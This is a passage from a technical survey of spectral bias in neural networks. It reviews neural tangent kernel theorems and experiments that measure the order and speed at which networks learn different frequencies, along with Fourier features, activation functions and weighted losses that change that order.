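The number of examples must be at least of order max(1/g², M⁴r²)/ε², where M is the largest absolute value that any of the r eigenfunctions takes. The width must be at least a polynomial in t, 1/λ and 1/ε, and the proof uses a width of about λ⁻¹⁴·ε⁻⁶. These conditions omit logarithmic factors. The network multiplies its output by a small factor so that the output starts close to zero.

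The proof first shows by induction that, for a fixed output factor, the weights stay within a distance of order t/(λ√m) of their starting point. Within that distance, every training step follows the limiting kernel up to an error proportional to the cube root of the distance. Finally, the proof replaces the eigenvectors of the sampled kernel matrix with the true eigenfunctions. This replacement needs many examples if the gap g is small, because sampling easily mixes components with similar eigenvalues.

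Apart from logarithmic factors, the required width does not depend on the number of examples or on the smallest eigenvalue. A network too narrow to fit all its training data can therefore provably learn the leading components, even if the target contains others that it never learns. Components with smaller eigenvalues require wider networks and more time.

Two corollaries cover inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, where the leading components are the r spherical harmonics of degree up to L:

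- If L is much larger than d, λ is of order L^(−d). The number of examples must be at least of order max(L^(2d), L^(2d−4)·r²)/ε², and the width polynomial in t, L^d and 1/ε.
- If d is much larger than L, the number of examples must be at least of order d^(2L)·r²/ε², and the width polynomial in t, a power of d that grows with L, and 1/ε. With the exponent corrected as in the previous section, λ is of order d^(−L).

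In their Remark 4.8, Cao and colleagues call this exponential dependence on the degree or the dimension unavoidable, because a network can learn at most n independent components from n examples, and in high dimensions there are about d^L harmonics of degree up to L. The argument is sound, but it shows only that about d^L examples are necessary, whereas the corollary requires about d^(4L), since r is of order d^L. In ten dimensions, there are 65 harmonics of degree up to 2, so at least 65 examples are necessary, but the theorem's condition M⁴r² comes to about 12 million before the division by ε². Cao and colleagues used only 1,000 examples when they timed the learning of harmonics in ten dimensions.

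A more serious limitation is that the theorem gives only an upper bound. It guarantees that the leading part of the residual becomes small by a certain time, but not that the other components are still large then. A network that learned every frequency at the same high speed would also satisfy the theorem. The bound applies the rate of the slowest leading component to the whole group. Applying it to larger groups gives later time limits, but proving that the network learns high frequencies later requires a lower bound on their residual.

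### Why kernel errors matter most for small eigenvalues

Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, start from an exact formula that provides bounds in both directions. Let G be the limiting kernel matrix divided by n, and Gₛ the network's own matrix at time s. The residual obeys dr/ds = −Gₛr, which is the same as dr/ds = −Gr + (G − Gₛ)r. Solving this equation gives

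r(t) = exp(−Gt)·r(0) + ∫ exp(−G(t − s)) · (G − Gₛ) · r(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

The first term is the ideal decay. The integral collects the effects of all kernel errors up to time t, and each effect itself decays after it arises. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the integral is at most

D · ‖r(0)‖ · (1 − exp(−λt))/λ,

where D is the largest kernel error up to time t. In the two-input example from the background section, the eigenvalues were 1 and 0.01. A kernel error of D = 0.001 can shift the fast component by at most 0.1% of the initial residual, but it can shift the slow component by up to 10%. Components with large eigenvalues correct such disturbances quickly, whereas the others accumulate them. A network can therefore follow the kernel's predictions closely at low frequencies and poorly at high ones.

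Applying the formula to the training inputs gives a theorem like that of Arora and colleagues, but for smooth activation functions and with all parameters trained. The required width is of order d·n⁵/(ε²λ₀⁴), which is smaller than theirs by a factor of about n²/d if one ignores the probability of failure. For 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, it is still at least 10¹⁶.

### Outside the training set

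The results so far concern the training inputs, but a network can be right on those and wrong between them. To cover the whole input distribution, Bowman and Montúfar replace the matrix G with the averaged kernel from the eigenfunction equation. This adds a part to the error, because gradient descent averages over n examples instead of the whole distribution. In their theorem for one hidden layer, this part shrinks as √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters. The network therefore needs many more examples than parameters, whereas this theory usually assumes many more parameters than examples.

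In *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks in the Kernel Regime*, Bowman and Montúfar removed that condition and extended the result to fully connected, convolutional and residual networks of any fixed depth. Let r*(t) be the ideal residual for infinite width and unlimited data. Up to a chosen stopping time T, with high probability,

‖r(t) − r*(t)‖² ≤ t²·ε,

where the left side is an average over the whole input distribution. The width must be at least of order T⁴/ε² and the number of examples at least of order T²/ε², up to logarithms. The target can be any bounded function. For a fixed T, width and sample size can grow at the same rate while the error goes to zero.

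The proof does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue because it follows training only up to time T. Under continuous gradient descent, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the parameters. By time t the parameters have therefore moved at most √(t·L₀), where L₀ is the initial loss, even if some components of the error have hardly begun to shrink. The proof also needs no condition on the number of parameters, because most directions in parameter space barely affect the output. Bowman and Montúfar count only the directions whose effect exceeds a given threshold, and this number stays bounded as the width grows.

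The table compares the requirements for a root-mean-square error of e and components with eigenvalues of at least λ. It uses λ = e = 0.1 and ignores constants and logarithms. On the circle, frequency 2 has an eigenvalue of about 0.1 in the kernel of Cao and colleagues.

| Theorem | Inputs covered | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Training inputs | λ⁻¹⁴e⁻⁶ = 10²⁰ | At least 10⁴ |
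| Bowman and Montúfar, one hidden layer, d = 10 | Whole distribution | λ⁻⁴e⁻² = 10⁶ | About 10¹³ |
| Bowman and Montúfar, fixed depth | Whole distribution | λ⁻⁸e⁻⁴ = 10¹² | λ⁻⁶e⁻⁴ = 10¹⁰ |

Because these bounds work in both directions, they also prove that slow components are still unlearned at a given time. For the ReLU kernel on the circle, 5% of the frequency-4 error and 81% of the frequency-14 error remain at t = 783. If a network with a smooth activation function had the same eigenvalues, the theorem for deep networks would require about 10²⁷ units per layer to guarantee both figures to within 0.1, and the theorem for one hidden layer would require about 4 × 10¹³. These theorems therefore prove that sufficiently wide networks with suitable eigenvalues learn low frequencies first, but they do not prove it for any network that anyone has trained.

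### The frozen kernel on low frequencies

Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, isolates the part of the error present before training. The paper considers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs spaced evenly around the circle. All weights and hidden biases contribute to the kernel, which is frozen at its initial value. Restricting this kernel to the constant function and the sines and cosines of frequency up to K gives a matrix with 2K + 1 rows. At infinite width, this matrix is diagonal, with the kernel's eigenvalues on the diagonal. At width m, it is the average of m independent random matrices, one for each hidden unit, each with the infinite-width matrix as its mean. For fixed K, all its entries are therefore within order 1/√m of their limits with high probability.

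An error of fixed size matters more for a small eigenvalue. At a width of m = 10,000, 1/√m is 0.01, which is about 3% of this network's eigenvalue for frequency 1 (0.35) but about 19 times its eigenvalue for frequency 14 (0.00053).

This comparison overstates the problem for the diagonal entries. The gradient of a single ReLU unit contains a wave of frequency k with an amplitude of order 1/k. The unit therefore adds only about 1/k² to the diagonal entry for that wave, and the eigenvalue is also of order 1/k². So the random error on the diagonal is roughly the same fraction of every eigenvalue. The entries that connect frequency k with the constant are larger, of order 1/(k√m). An error in the constant part of the output can disturb a slow high-frequency component through these entries.

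Kalvankar also proves that, for a fixed K, replacing the circle with n random points causes errors of order 1/√n. On average, a wave with eigenvalue λ starts to decay on those points at the rate (1 − 1/n)·λ + Θ(0)/n, where Θ(0) is the kernel's value at identical inputs. The Θ(0)/n term comes from each example's direct effect on its own output. In this network Θ(0) is 1.5, so with 1,000 examples the term is 0.0015, and the frequency-14 wave initially decays almost four times as fast on the training points as its eigenvalue predicts. Measuring error only on the training points can therefore make a network's bias against high frequencies look weaker than it is on the whole circle.

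The theorem does not cover a kernel that changes during training, and Kalvankar names a theory of that case as the main open problem.

### Depth relative to width

All the theorems for deep networks keep the depth fixed while the width grows. Bowman and Montúfar call this essential and cite Hanin and Nica's 2020 paper *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* for what goes wrong otherwise. Hanin and Nica showed that the fluctuations of the tangent kernel in random ReLU networks depend on the ratio of depth to width.

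The ratio of depth L to width m matters because random variation compounds across layers. With the usual scaling, each ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of its input by a random factor (2/m) · Σᵢ max(0, gᵢ)², where the m variables gᵢ are independent standard normals. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. After L layers, the product of these factors also has mean 1, but its variance is (1 + 5/m)^L − 1, or about exp(5L/m) − 1. The kernel depends on these squared lengths, so it is random too.

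For three layers of 1,000 units, the standard deviation of the product is about 12% of the mean. For 50 layers of the same width it is 53%, and for 1,000 layers it is about 12 times the mean. If depth and width grow together, the randomness never averages out. Part of it is common to all inputs and only changes the overall speed of training. The part that differs between inputs can change the eigenfunctions and therefore the order of learning.

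### Remaining assumptions

All these theorems about training assume the squared loss, and this assumption is hard to remove because the separate exponential decays are specific to that loss. They also assume that the training steps are tiny or infinitely small and that each step uses all the examples, so they don't cover the noise from small random batches. Most of the theorems cover only one hidden layer. Arora and colleagues train only the hidden weights, as do Su and Yang, and Bowman and Montúfar exclude ReLU.

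The theorems also assume idealised data. The inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, often on the unit sphere, and the labels are bounded and usually exact values of a target function. Explicit results about frequency require inputs spread evenly over a circle or sphere.

Some of these conditions may only reflect the methods of proof. Several theorems assume an initial output of exactly zero, obtained by pairing units or whole networks with opposite signs, and Bowman and Montúfar believe this is not strictly necessary. Su and Yang suggest that their analysis might also cover other starting points at a width of order n².

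The factor 1/√m in front of the output, or an equivalent scaling, is a more fundamental condition, because every proof depends on the weights staying near their initial values. With a factor of 1/m, these theorems do not apply, however wide the network is.

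## Experiments that time the learning of known frequencies

Researchers can build a target function from waves of chosen frequencies and track a network's error in each wave during training. The first such experiments, in 2018, established only the order in which networks learn the waves, and did not use the tangent kernel. Later experiments measured how training time grows with frequency, a relationship the kernel predicts.

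### Sums of sine waves

Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, which made 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 oscillations between 0 and 1. They sampled the target at 200 evenly spaced points, so the fastest wave had four points per oscillation. Each run lasted a fixed 80,000 steps, and every step used the full dataset. Every 100 steps, they measured the size of each wave in the output as a fraction of its size in the target. They averaged these fractions over ten runs with different random phases.

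When all the waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted them in order from lowest frequency to highest. In a second version, the amplitude rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. The highest-frequency wave then contributed 100 times as much to the initial squared error as the lowest, but the network still fitted the low frequencies first.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, independently found the same order. Their target was sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 and sampled at 600 points between −10 and 10. The network had four hidden layers of 100 or 200 tanh units. The relative errors at the four main peaks of the target's spectrum fell in order of frequency, lowest first. A follow-up experiment in *Frequency Principle* gave the same result with a single hidden layer of 8,000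 tanh units and three waves of equal amplitude.

The networks learned the frequencies in a clear order only when the initial weights were small. Xu and colleagues compared initial weights with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10 on a staircase-shaped target. Both networks fitted the 600 training points, but the one with large initial weights fluctuated between them. The kernel formula for a fully trained network explains part of this, because in that formula the random initial function remains between the training inputs.

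All these experiments used Adam, an optimiser that gives every parameter its own step size, so the rule exp(−λt) does not directly apply to them. The choice of optimiser can greatly affect the order of learning. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* describes a test in which a two-layer network with 80 hidden units learned a sum of three waves from 100 training points. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the network learned the frequencies in the usual order. Under the Gauss–Newton method, which rescales each step using the curvature of the loss, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at nearly the same rate. A damped version of the method replaces the decay rate λ with λ/(μ + λ). In the two-input example from the background section, μ = 0.01 would change rates of 1 and 0.01 to 0.99 and 0.5. The advantage ended once training left the kernel regime.

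*Frequency Principle* compares a network with the Jacobi method, a classical iterative solver, on the same differential equation. The network found the low frequencies of the solution first, while the Jacobi method found the high ones first, so the target alone does not determine the order either.

### Explanations without the kernel

Rahaman and colleagues explained their result by the size of the weights. A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces, whose amplitude at frequency k falls as 1/k². The factor in front of 1/k² can be large only if the function has steep slopes or many pieces. Steep slopes require large weights, which gradient descent builds up gradually, so the network learns high frequencies later.

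Their measurements support this account. The norms of the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies, and in a separate test, capping the weights kept a network from learning those frequencies. In the kernel regime the weights barely change, so the experiment that gave spectral bias its name probably ran at least partly outside the regime where the kernel explanation holds.

A second argument in the same paper is closer to the kernel analysis. With one input, the gradient of the output's frequency-k part with respect to the parameters is at most of order 1/k. Rahaman and colleagues treat the speed of the parameters as independent of k, so they conclude that the error at that frequency changes at a rate of at most order 1/k. But if the residual is a single wave of frequency k, the parameters move at a speed proportional to that gradient. The rate then contains the factor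 1/k twice, like the factor 0.1 in the two-input example, and becomes 1/k², which matches the kernel result.

*Frequency Principle* instead starts from the smoothness of tanh. For a network with one hidden layer, it splits the loss into one part per frequency. For any two frequencies the network has not yet fitted, the lower one's part of the loss has the larger gradient with respect to every parameter, except on a small fraction of possible input weights. If all the weights lie within δ of zero, this fraction is at most C·exp(−c/δ) for constants c and C. The guarantee does not extend to large weights, which is consistent with the failure Xu and colleagues observed. All these explanations predict the same order, so observing that order is not enough to tell which is correct.

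Rahaman and colleagues also tested how robust each frequency in a trained network's output is to changes in the parameters. They moved all the parameters a fixed distance in a random direction and averaged the effect over 100 directions. The high-frequency waves were much less robust than the low-frequency ones. They took this to mean that the parameter settings that express high frequencies occupy a small volume of parameter space. This bears more on which functions are probable at initialisation than on which ones a network learns first.

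The comparison of architectures used a target with a single spike, which contains all frequencies equally. After 60,000 steps, adding layers had greatly improved the fit at high frequencies, while widening the layers had helped much less. This is roughly consistent with the kernel theory, in which extra layers raise the high-frequency eigenvalues by a constant factor and extra width leaves the limiting kernel unchanged. But the networks in the depth test had only 16 units per layer, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

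### Frequency along a winding curve

"Frequency" has to mean frequency in the input coordinates. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 inputs on a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with 4, 10 or 16 petals. The target was always the same sum of waves, which made 20 to 200 oscillations along the curve. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies sooner.

This happens because a function can vary slowly across the plane and still oscillate rapidly along a curve that keeps winding in and out. On a flower-shaped curve, the network can therefore fit a fast wave along the curve with a slower function of the two coordinates. This makes the order in which a network learns frequencies hard to predict for real data, whose shape in input space is unknown.

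### Noise of a chosen frequency on MNIST

Computing every frequency of a function of 784 pixels is impractical, so Rahaman and colleagues added a known wave to the labels. They took two classes of MNIST digits, labeled 0 and 1, and added β·sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where β is the wave's amplitude, k sets its frequency, and ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm of the image's pixel values. They trained the same six-layer network on these labels and measured its error on new images with clean labels.

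Low-frequency noise raised the lowest error reached during training, and larger amplitudes raised it more. High-frequency noise barely affected this minimum because the network fitted the digits before the noise. In a second test, the noise consisted of eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, weighted towards the rapidly varying ones. The network matched the clean labels most closely after about 200 steps.

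*Frequency Principle* objects that the noise contaminates the labels, and that the test covers only one fairly shallow network with squared loss. The test adds the noise deliberately, to give the labels a component of known frequency. But this means it shows when a network learns an artificial wave, which may differ from natural labels in more than frequency.

Xu and colleagues left the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 unchanged and looked at frequencies along the direction in which the images vary most. Fully connected and convolutional networks fitted the selected frequency peaks from low to high. To cover all directions at once, *Frequency Principle* averages the labels of nearby images and treats the average as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part. The relative error fell much faster in the low-frequency part for every averaging distance shown, including in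 VGG16, a large convolutional network trained with cross-entropy. The averaging method shows which of two broad bands is learned first, but not when any particular frequency is learned.

### Time to 5% error

Basri and colleagues were the first to compare networks' learning times directly with the kernel's. They trained a separate network on each frequency, with a single wave or spherical harmonic as the target, and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until the error fell to 5% of its original value. They estimated the exponent p for which the time grows as kᵖ, where k is the frequency.

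| Inputs | Network | Width | Examples | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | One hidden layer, no biases | 4,000 | 1,001 | 2 | 2.15 |
| Circle | One hidden layer, biases | 4,000 | 1,001 | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Five hidden layers | 256 | 1,001 | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Residual, ten hidden layers | 256 | 1,001 | 2 | 2.11 |
| Sphere in three dimensions | One hidden layer, no biases | 16,000 | 1,001 | 3 | 2.74 |
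| Sphere in three dimensions | One hidden layer, biases | 16,000 | 1,001 | 3 | 2.87 |
| Sphere in three dimensions | Residual, ten hidden layers | 256 | 5,000 | 3 | 3.13 |

The rows for networks without biases exclude odd frequencies of 3 and above, which these networks cannot represent. For the deep networks, the circle or sphere lay at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space. A residual network trained with cross-entropy on a two-class version of the task gave an exponent of 2.34 on the circle.

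Small departures from an exponent of 2 are consistent with the theory, because its eigenvalues follow an exact power law only at high frequencies. Between k = 4 and k = 14, for example, the formula for even frequencies implies an exponent of 2.14. The results do exclude some alternatives. The exponent on the circle would be 4 if only the output layer mattered, and a smooth kernel would give no fixed exponent.

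The agreement also holds far outside the conditions the proofs assume. The prediction rests on a theorem by Arora and colleagues, which covers networks with one hidden layer and requires a far greater width and much smaller initial weights than Basri and colleagues used.

The comparison tests only the shape of the curve, because Basri and colleagues multiplied the predicted times by a constant chosen to fit the measurements. They say the constant reflects the length of each gradient step. For the shallow networks, the theory fixes this constant. With biases, 1,001 examples and their step size of 0.01, it predicts about 77 steps for k = 4 and 1,140 for k = 14. Comparing these predictions directly with the measurements would have been a stronger test. If the kernel had grown tenfold early in training, equally at all frequencies, the fitted constant would have absorbed the change and the exponent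 would have been the same. An exponent near 2 is therefore weak evidence that the kernel stayed fixed.

The lowest frequencies took slightly longer to learn than predicted. The NeurIPS 2019 paper attributes the delay to initialisation. This is plausible because the network must unlearn its random starting function, which contains waves that take longer to unlearn than a low-frequency target takes to learn.

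### Two waves in one network

Training on one frequency at a time cannot show whether components decay independently when a target contains several frequencies. One figure in the paper by Basri and colleagues does combine two waves, k = 4 and k = 14. The network fits the k = 4 wave after 50 epochs and the whole target after about 22,000, a ratio of about 440, whereas the two eigenvalues differ by a factor of only 14.6.

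A stricter standard for the second wave can hardly explain the gap. If 50 epochs had only halved the error at k = 4, the error at k = 14 would halve every 730 epochs under the kernel's rule. After 22,000 epochs, it would be about a billionth of its starting size.

The paper gives the two frequencies and the two epoch counts for this figure, but not the network, the step size, the amplitudes or the criterion for when a wave counts as fitted. One possible explanation is that only the output layer was trained, as it was for another figure in the paper. Without biases, this would raise the expected ratio to 169, and a stricter criterion for the second wave could account for the remaining difference. The paper does not confirm this, but the code that Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) published for generating its graphs may settle the question. Until someone checks the code, the figure illustrates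 the order of learning but does not support the predicted times.

Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, trained a four-layer tanh network with 128 hidden units on four waves of equal amplitude, which made 1, 3, 7 and 15 oscillations between 0 and 1. The network took 158 times as many iterations to learn the wave with 15 oscillations as the wave with one. If learning time grew as the square of the frequency, the ratio would be 225. The measured ratio corresponds to an exponent of about 1.87.

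Duraisamy also estimated the kernel's eigenvalue for each wave on a grid of 256 points. The estimates fell as k^(−2.01), which the paper presents as the theoretical rate for smooth activation functions. That interpretation seems wrong, because on a circle the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel fall faster than any power of k. The likely source of the exponent is the ends of the interval. The estimate for frequency k is the average of K(x, x′) · sin 2πkx · sin 2πkx′ over both inputs, up to a constant. For a smooth kernel, integrating by parts leaves mainly

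(K(0, 0) − 2K(0, 1) + K(1, 1)) / (2πk)²,

which falls as 1/k² for almost any smooth kernel. The waves are not eigenfunctions on an interval, so these estimates are averages over many eigenvalues. They give the speed at which a fixed kernel starts to reduce each wave, but not the time it needs to finish.

### Ten dimensions and uneven data

Cao and colleagues tested a higher-dimensional target, a sum of harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4 on the sphere in ten dimensions. They left out degree 3 because their network had no biases. The network had one hidden layer of 4,096 ReLU units, and they trained it on 1,000 examples with plain gradient descent. This setting is close to that of their theorem except in width and sample size. The components converged from lowest degree to highest, even when the higher degrees had larger amplitudes. Once smoothed over 20 steps to remove heavy oscillations, the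 error curves were nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, as exponential decay requires.

The paper reports no learning times to compare with the eigenvalues, and such a comparison would depend on which inputs are used to measure the error. For this kernel, the Funk–Hecke formula gives eigenvalues of about 0.075, 0.0057 and 0.000057 for the three degrees, so degree 4 should take about 1,300 times as long to learn as degree 1. But the main curves show the error on the training inputs. As in Kalvankar's analysis, each training example's direct effect on its own output adds about 0.0015 to every initial rate, which reduces the initial ratio between the rates for degrees 1 and 4 to about 50. Most of the early progress on degree 4 in these curves would then be memorisation of individual examples. An appendix also shows the error on freshly sampled inputs, where this direct effect is absent.

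Sums of cosines and of even powers, which contain many degrees, gave less regular curves. Some components of the error did not fall steadily at first, which Cao and colleagues attribute to components they were not tracking. The later decay matched the predicted pattern.

The order by degree also held when inputs were unevenly distributed. The tests used the unevenly filled sphere, a Gaussian distribution stretched by different amounts in different directions, and a mixture of three such Gaussians, with every input rescaled to length 1. These tests average over all inputs, which can hide local exceptions. Basri and colleagues show one in their later paper on uneven data. A network took 40 epochs to fit a slow wave well where examples were sparse, and by then it had fitted most of a fast wave where they were dense.

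## Experiments that change the order by changing the kernel

If the kernel's eigenvalues cause the order of learning, changing the eigenvalues should change the order in a predictable way. Researchers have tried this by altering the network's inputs, activation function, loss and optimiser. The results support the kernel explanation only if the kernel still describes how the altered network trains. An intervention can also change how much the hidden layers learn, which could itself change the order.

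### Fourier feature inputs

A coordinate network stores a single image or scene. Its input is a position, such as the two coordinates of a pixel, and its output is the colour there. Plain ReLU networks give blurred results on this task. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, replace each position v with a list of waves before it enters the network:

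γ(v) = (a₁ cos 2πb₁·v, a₁ sin 2πb₁·v, a₂ cos 2πb₂·v, a₂ sin 2πb₂·v, …).

The inner product of two mapped positions is Σⱼ aⱼ² cos(2πbⱼ·(v − v′)), so all mapped positions have the same length. For inputs of equal length, the tangent kernel of a fully connected network is a function h of their inner product. The kernel of the whole system is therefore stationary, meaning it depends only on the difference v − v′. A plain network's kernel is not stationary, and in one test such a network fitted a bump centred at zero well but fitted the same bump poorly elsewhere.

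The frequencies bⱼ and amplitudes aⱼ set the eigenvalues. Suppose that v is a single number between 0 and 1. Mapping it with frequency 1 alone wraps the interval once round the circle, so the learning times are those calculated earlier for the ReLU kernel with biases, h(t) = (t + 1) · (π − arccos t)/(4π). Adding frequency 4 with equal weight (a₁² = a₂² = ½) changes the inner product to t = ½cos θ + ½cos 4θ, where θ = 2π(v − v′). Numerical integration then gives the following times to 5% error:

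| Frequency in the target | Mapping with frequency 1 | Mapping with frequencies 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 54 |
| 2 | 106 | 360 |
| 3 | 532 | 220 |
| 4 | 783 | 54 |
| 5 | 1,480 | 230 |

The network now learns frequency 4 as fast as frequency 1, and frequency 2 last of the five. Frequencies 3 and 5 speed up because h is nonlinear. Its expansion contains t², which includes the product cos θ · cos 4θ, a sum of waves of frequencies 3 and 5. Frequencies 1 and 2 slow down because the eigenvalues must still add up to h(1) = ½, so the mapping can only redistribute speed.

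Tancik and colleagues tested this on 32 evenly spaced samples of a random function, using ReLU networks with four layers of 1,024 units. The mapping gave each frequency j from 1 to 16 an amplitude of 1/jᵖ, so a smaller p gave more weight to high frequencies. When the mapping contained only frequency 1, the high-frequency error hardly fell. As p decreased, this error fell faster and the training loss improved. The infinite-width kernel accurately predicted the effect of p on the losses, so feature learning is unlikely to explain the effect in this experiment.

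The error between the training points was lowest at p = 1 and rose again for smaller p. At 32 evenly spaced points, waves of frequency 3 and 29 have the same values, and kernel regression divides the fit between them in proportion to their eigenvalues. If the bandwidth is too large, frequency 29 gets a substantial share and the fitted function oscillates between the points.

For images and scenes, Tancik and colleagues drew 256 random frequency vectors from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, because a complete list of frequencies would be too long. They measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels when the squared error falls tenfold.

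| Task | No mapping | Random Fourier features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 19.3 dB | 25.6 dB |
| Images of text | 18.4 dB | 30.5 dB |
| 3D scenes from photographs | 22.4 dB | 25.5 dB |

The squared error fell to about a quarter for natural images, a sixteenth for text and half for 3D scenes. For natural images, σ = 10 worked best, while smaller values gave blurred images and larger values gave noisy ones. The shape of the distribution mattered much less than σ. These networks had only 256 units per layer and used Adam, to which the kernel formula does not apply, so the results show that the method is useful but are weaker evidence of why it works.

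### Reversing the order

Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, made a network learn the high frequency first. They begin with a model that has a single fixed frequency b and trains only its output weights. On the interval from 0 to 1 its kernel is cos b(x − x′), whose eigenfunctions are waves of that frequency with eigenvalues

λ = ½ · (1 ± (sin b)/b).

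For b = 1 the eigenvalues are 0.92 and 0.08, and for b = 10 they are 0.53 and 0.47. A larger b gives eigenfunctions that oscillate faster and learning speeds that are more equal. The paper's lemma for several frequencies implies that every eigenfunction oscillates at the root mean square of those frequencies. That seems wrong, because on the circle a kernel built from frequencies 1 and 4 has cos γ and cos 4γ as separate eigenfunctions.

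The main experiment does not depend on the lemma. Wang and colleagues trained a tanh network with four layers of 100 units on sin 2πx + sin 20πx, sampled at 100 points. The network learned the slow wave first when its random input frequencies had scale σ = 1, and the fast wave first when σ = 10. They conclude that spectral bias is really "eigenvector bias", a tendency to learn first whichever functions have the largest eigenvalues.

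They also checked whether the kernel changed during training. Its eigenvalues stayed almost fixed with σ = 10, but with σ = 1 they shifted and the weights moved much further. The reversed order therefore appeared in the run that stayed closer to the kernel regime, where the theory should work best. This check is incomplete because the eigenfunctions could change even if the eigenvalues don't.

The practical aim was to improve physics-informed neural networks, which learn the solution of a differential equation using a loss that penalises violations of the equation at sampled points and of the boundary conditions. Wang and colleagues used the one-dimensional Poisson equation, u″ = f, with the solution sin 2πx + 0.1 · sin 50πx. An ordinary tanh network did not find it in ten million training steps. They then passed x through two Fourier mappings, with σ = 1 and σ = 10, sent both through the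 same small network and combined the results in a linear output layer. After 40,000 steps the relative error was 0.14%.

The remedy's success does not fully confirm that spectral bias caused the failures. Taking the second derivative scales a wave of frequency k by a factor proportional to k². In an idealised periodic problem, training therefore reduces the error at that frequency at a rate proportional to k⁴λₖ, where λₖ is the kernel's eigenvalue. From 1 to 25 oscillations, k⁴ grows by a factor of about 390,000, so the network learns low frequencies first only if the eigenvalue falls by more than that. This is plausible for tanh, because the eigenvalues of smooth kernels fall so quickly. But Wang and colleagues leave the full spectrum of physics-informed networks to later work, and they present spectral bias as only one possible reason for the failures. Another is an imbalance between the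 equation and boundary terms of the loss.

### Activation functions and normalisation

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* compares ReLU with the hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. The analysis uses a network with fixed hidden units, f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · σ(x − i/n), in which only the n output weights train. The learning speeds are the eigenvalues of the matrix

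Mᵢⱼ = ∫ σ(x − i/n) · σ(x − j/n) dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

These are also the nonzero eigenvalues of the network's tangent kernel, which cannot change because the hidden units are fixed. Neighbouring ReLU units are active on almost the same inputs and have almost the same outputs, so their differences are very hard to learn. For ReLU units, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴. Hat functions of width 2/n, by contrast, overlap only with their nearest neighbours. Away from the ends of the interval, M has 2/(3n) on its diagonal and 1/(6n) beside it, which keeps the eigenvalues within a factor of about 3 of each other for any n.

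The experiments trained every layer. On sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x, tanh and ReLU networks with 8,000 hidden units learned the low frequencies first, while the hat network showed no such order. On the sum of ten waves that Rahaman and colleagues had used, a deep ReLU network had a training loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 epochs, and hat networks reached about 10⁻²² after 800 epochs.

These comparisons changed more than the activation function. In the three-wave test, the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 for the hat network and 0.1 for the others, and Xu and colleagues had already found that large initial weights can disrupt the usual order. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* includes a better-matched test, in which the ReLU and hat networks had the same distribution of initial weights and the same learning rate. The labels combined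 a slow two-dimensional wave with noise of a chosen frequency. The ReLU network fitted high-frequency noise later than low-frequency noise, whereas the hat network's error curves were nearly the same for every noise frequency. However, the test compressed the hat function by a factor of 100, which is equivalent to enlarging the hidden weights and biases by that factor. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the activation function matters, but does not show that the tangent kernel is the reason.

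Normalisation also changes the kernel's eigenvalues. In a plain coordinate network, the kernel is large and positive between almost any two inputs, so nearly constant functions have a very large eigenvalue. This limits the step size for every component. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's signal to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of examples. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks*, derive that both batch and layer normalisation greatly reduce the largest eigenvalue and barely change the average, so most of the other eigenvalues increase.

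Cai and colleagues object that Fourier features replace one bias with another, because the network learns well only the frequencies that match its mapping. The slow learning of frequency 2 in the example above illustrates this. Cai and colleagues' normalised networks reconstructed images and scenes more accurately, but normalisation also smooths the loss and allows larger steps, so we cannot attribute the improvement to the eigenvalues alone.

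### Losses that weight frequencies

Changing the loss can alter the learning order without changing the network, its inputs or its initial kernel. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2023) replaces the squared loss with ½ · r·Pr, where r is the vector of residuals and P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. If the kernel matrix Θ is fixed, the residuals obey dr/dt = −ΘPr, so the eigenvalues of ΘP determine the learning speeds.

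They choose P to approximate a Sobolev norm, which weights the squared error at frequency k by roughly k²ˢ. The exponent parameter s can be positive or negative, and s = 0 gives the ordinary squared loss. On a sphere in d dimensions the ReLU eigenvalues fall as k^(−d), so the learning speed at high frequencies is proportional to k^(2s−d). Setting s = d/2 cancels the bias toward low frequencies in that range, and a larger s reverses it. A negative s strengthens the bias, which helps if the labels contain high-frequency noise.

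On the circle d = 2, so s = 1 should make the speeds nearly equal. Multiplying the earlier eigenvalues by k² gives these times to 5% error:

| Frequency | Squared loss (s = 0) | Weighted loss (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106 | 27 |
| 3 | 532 | 59 |
| 4 | 783 | 49 |
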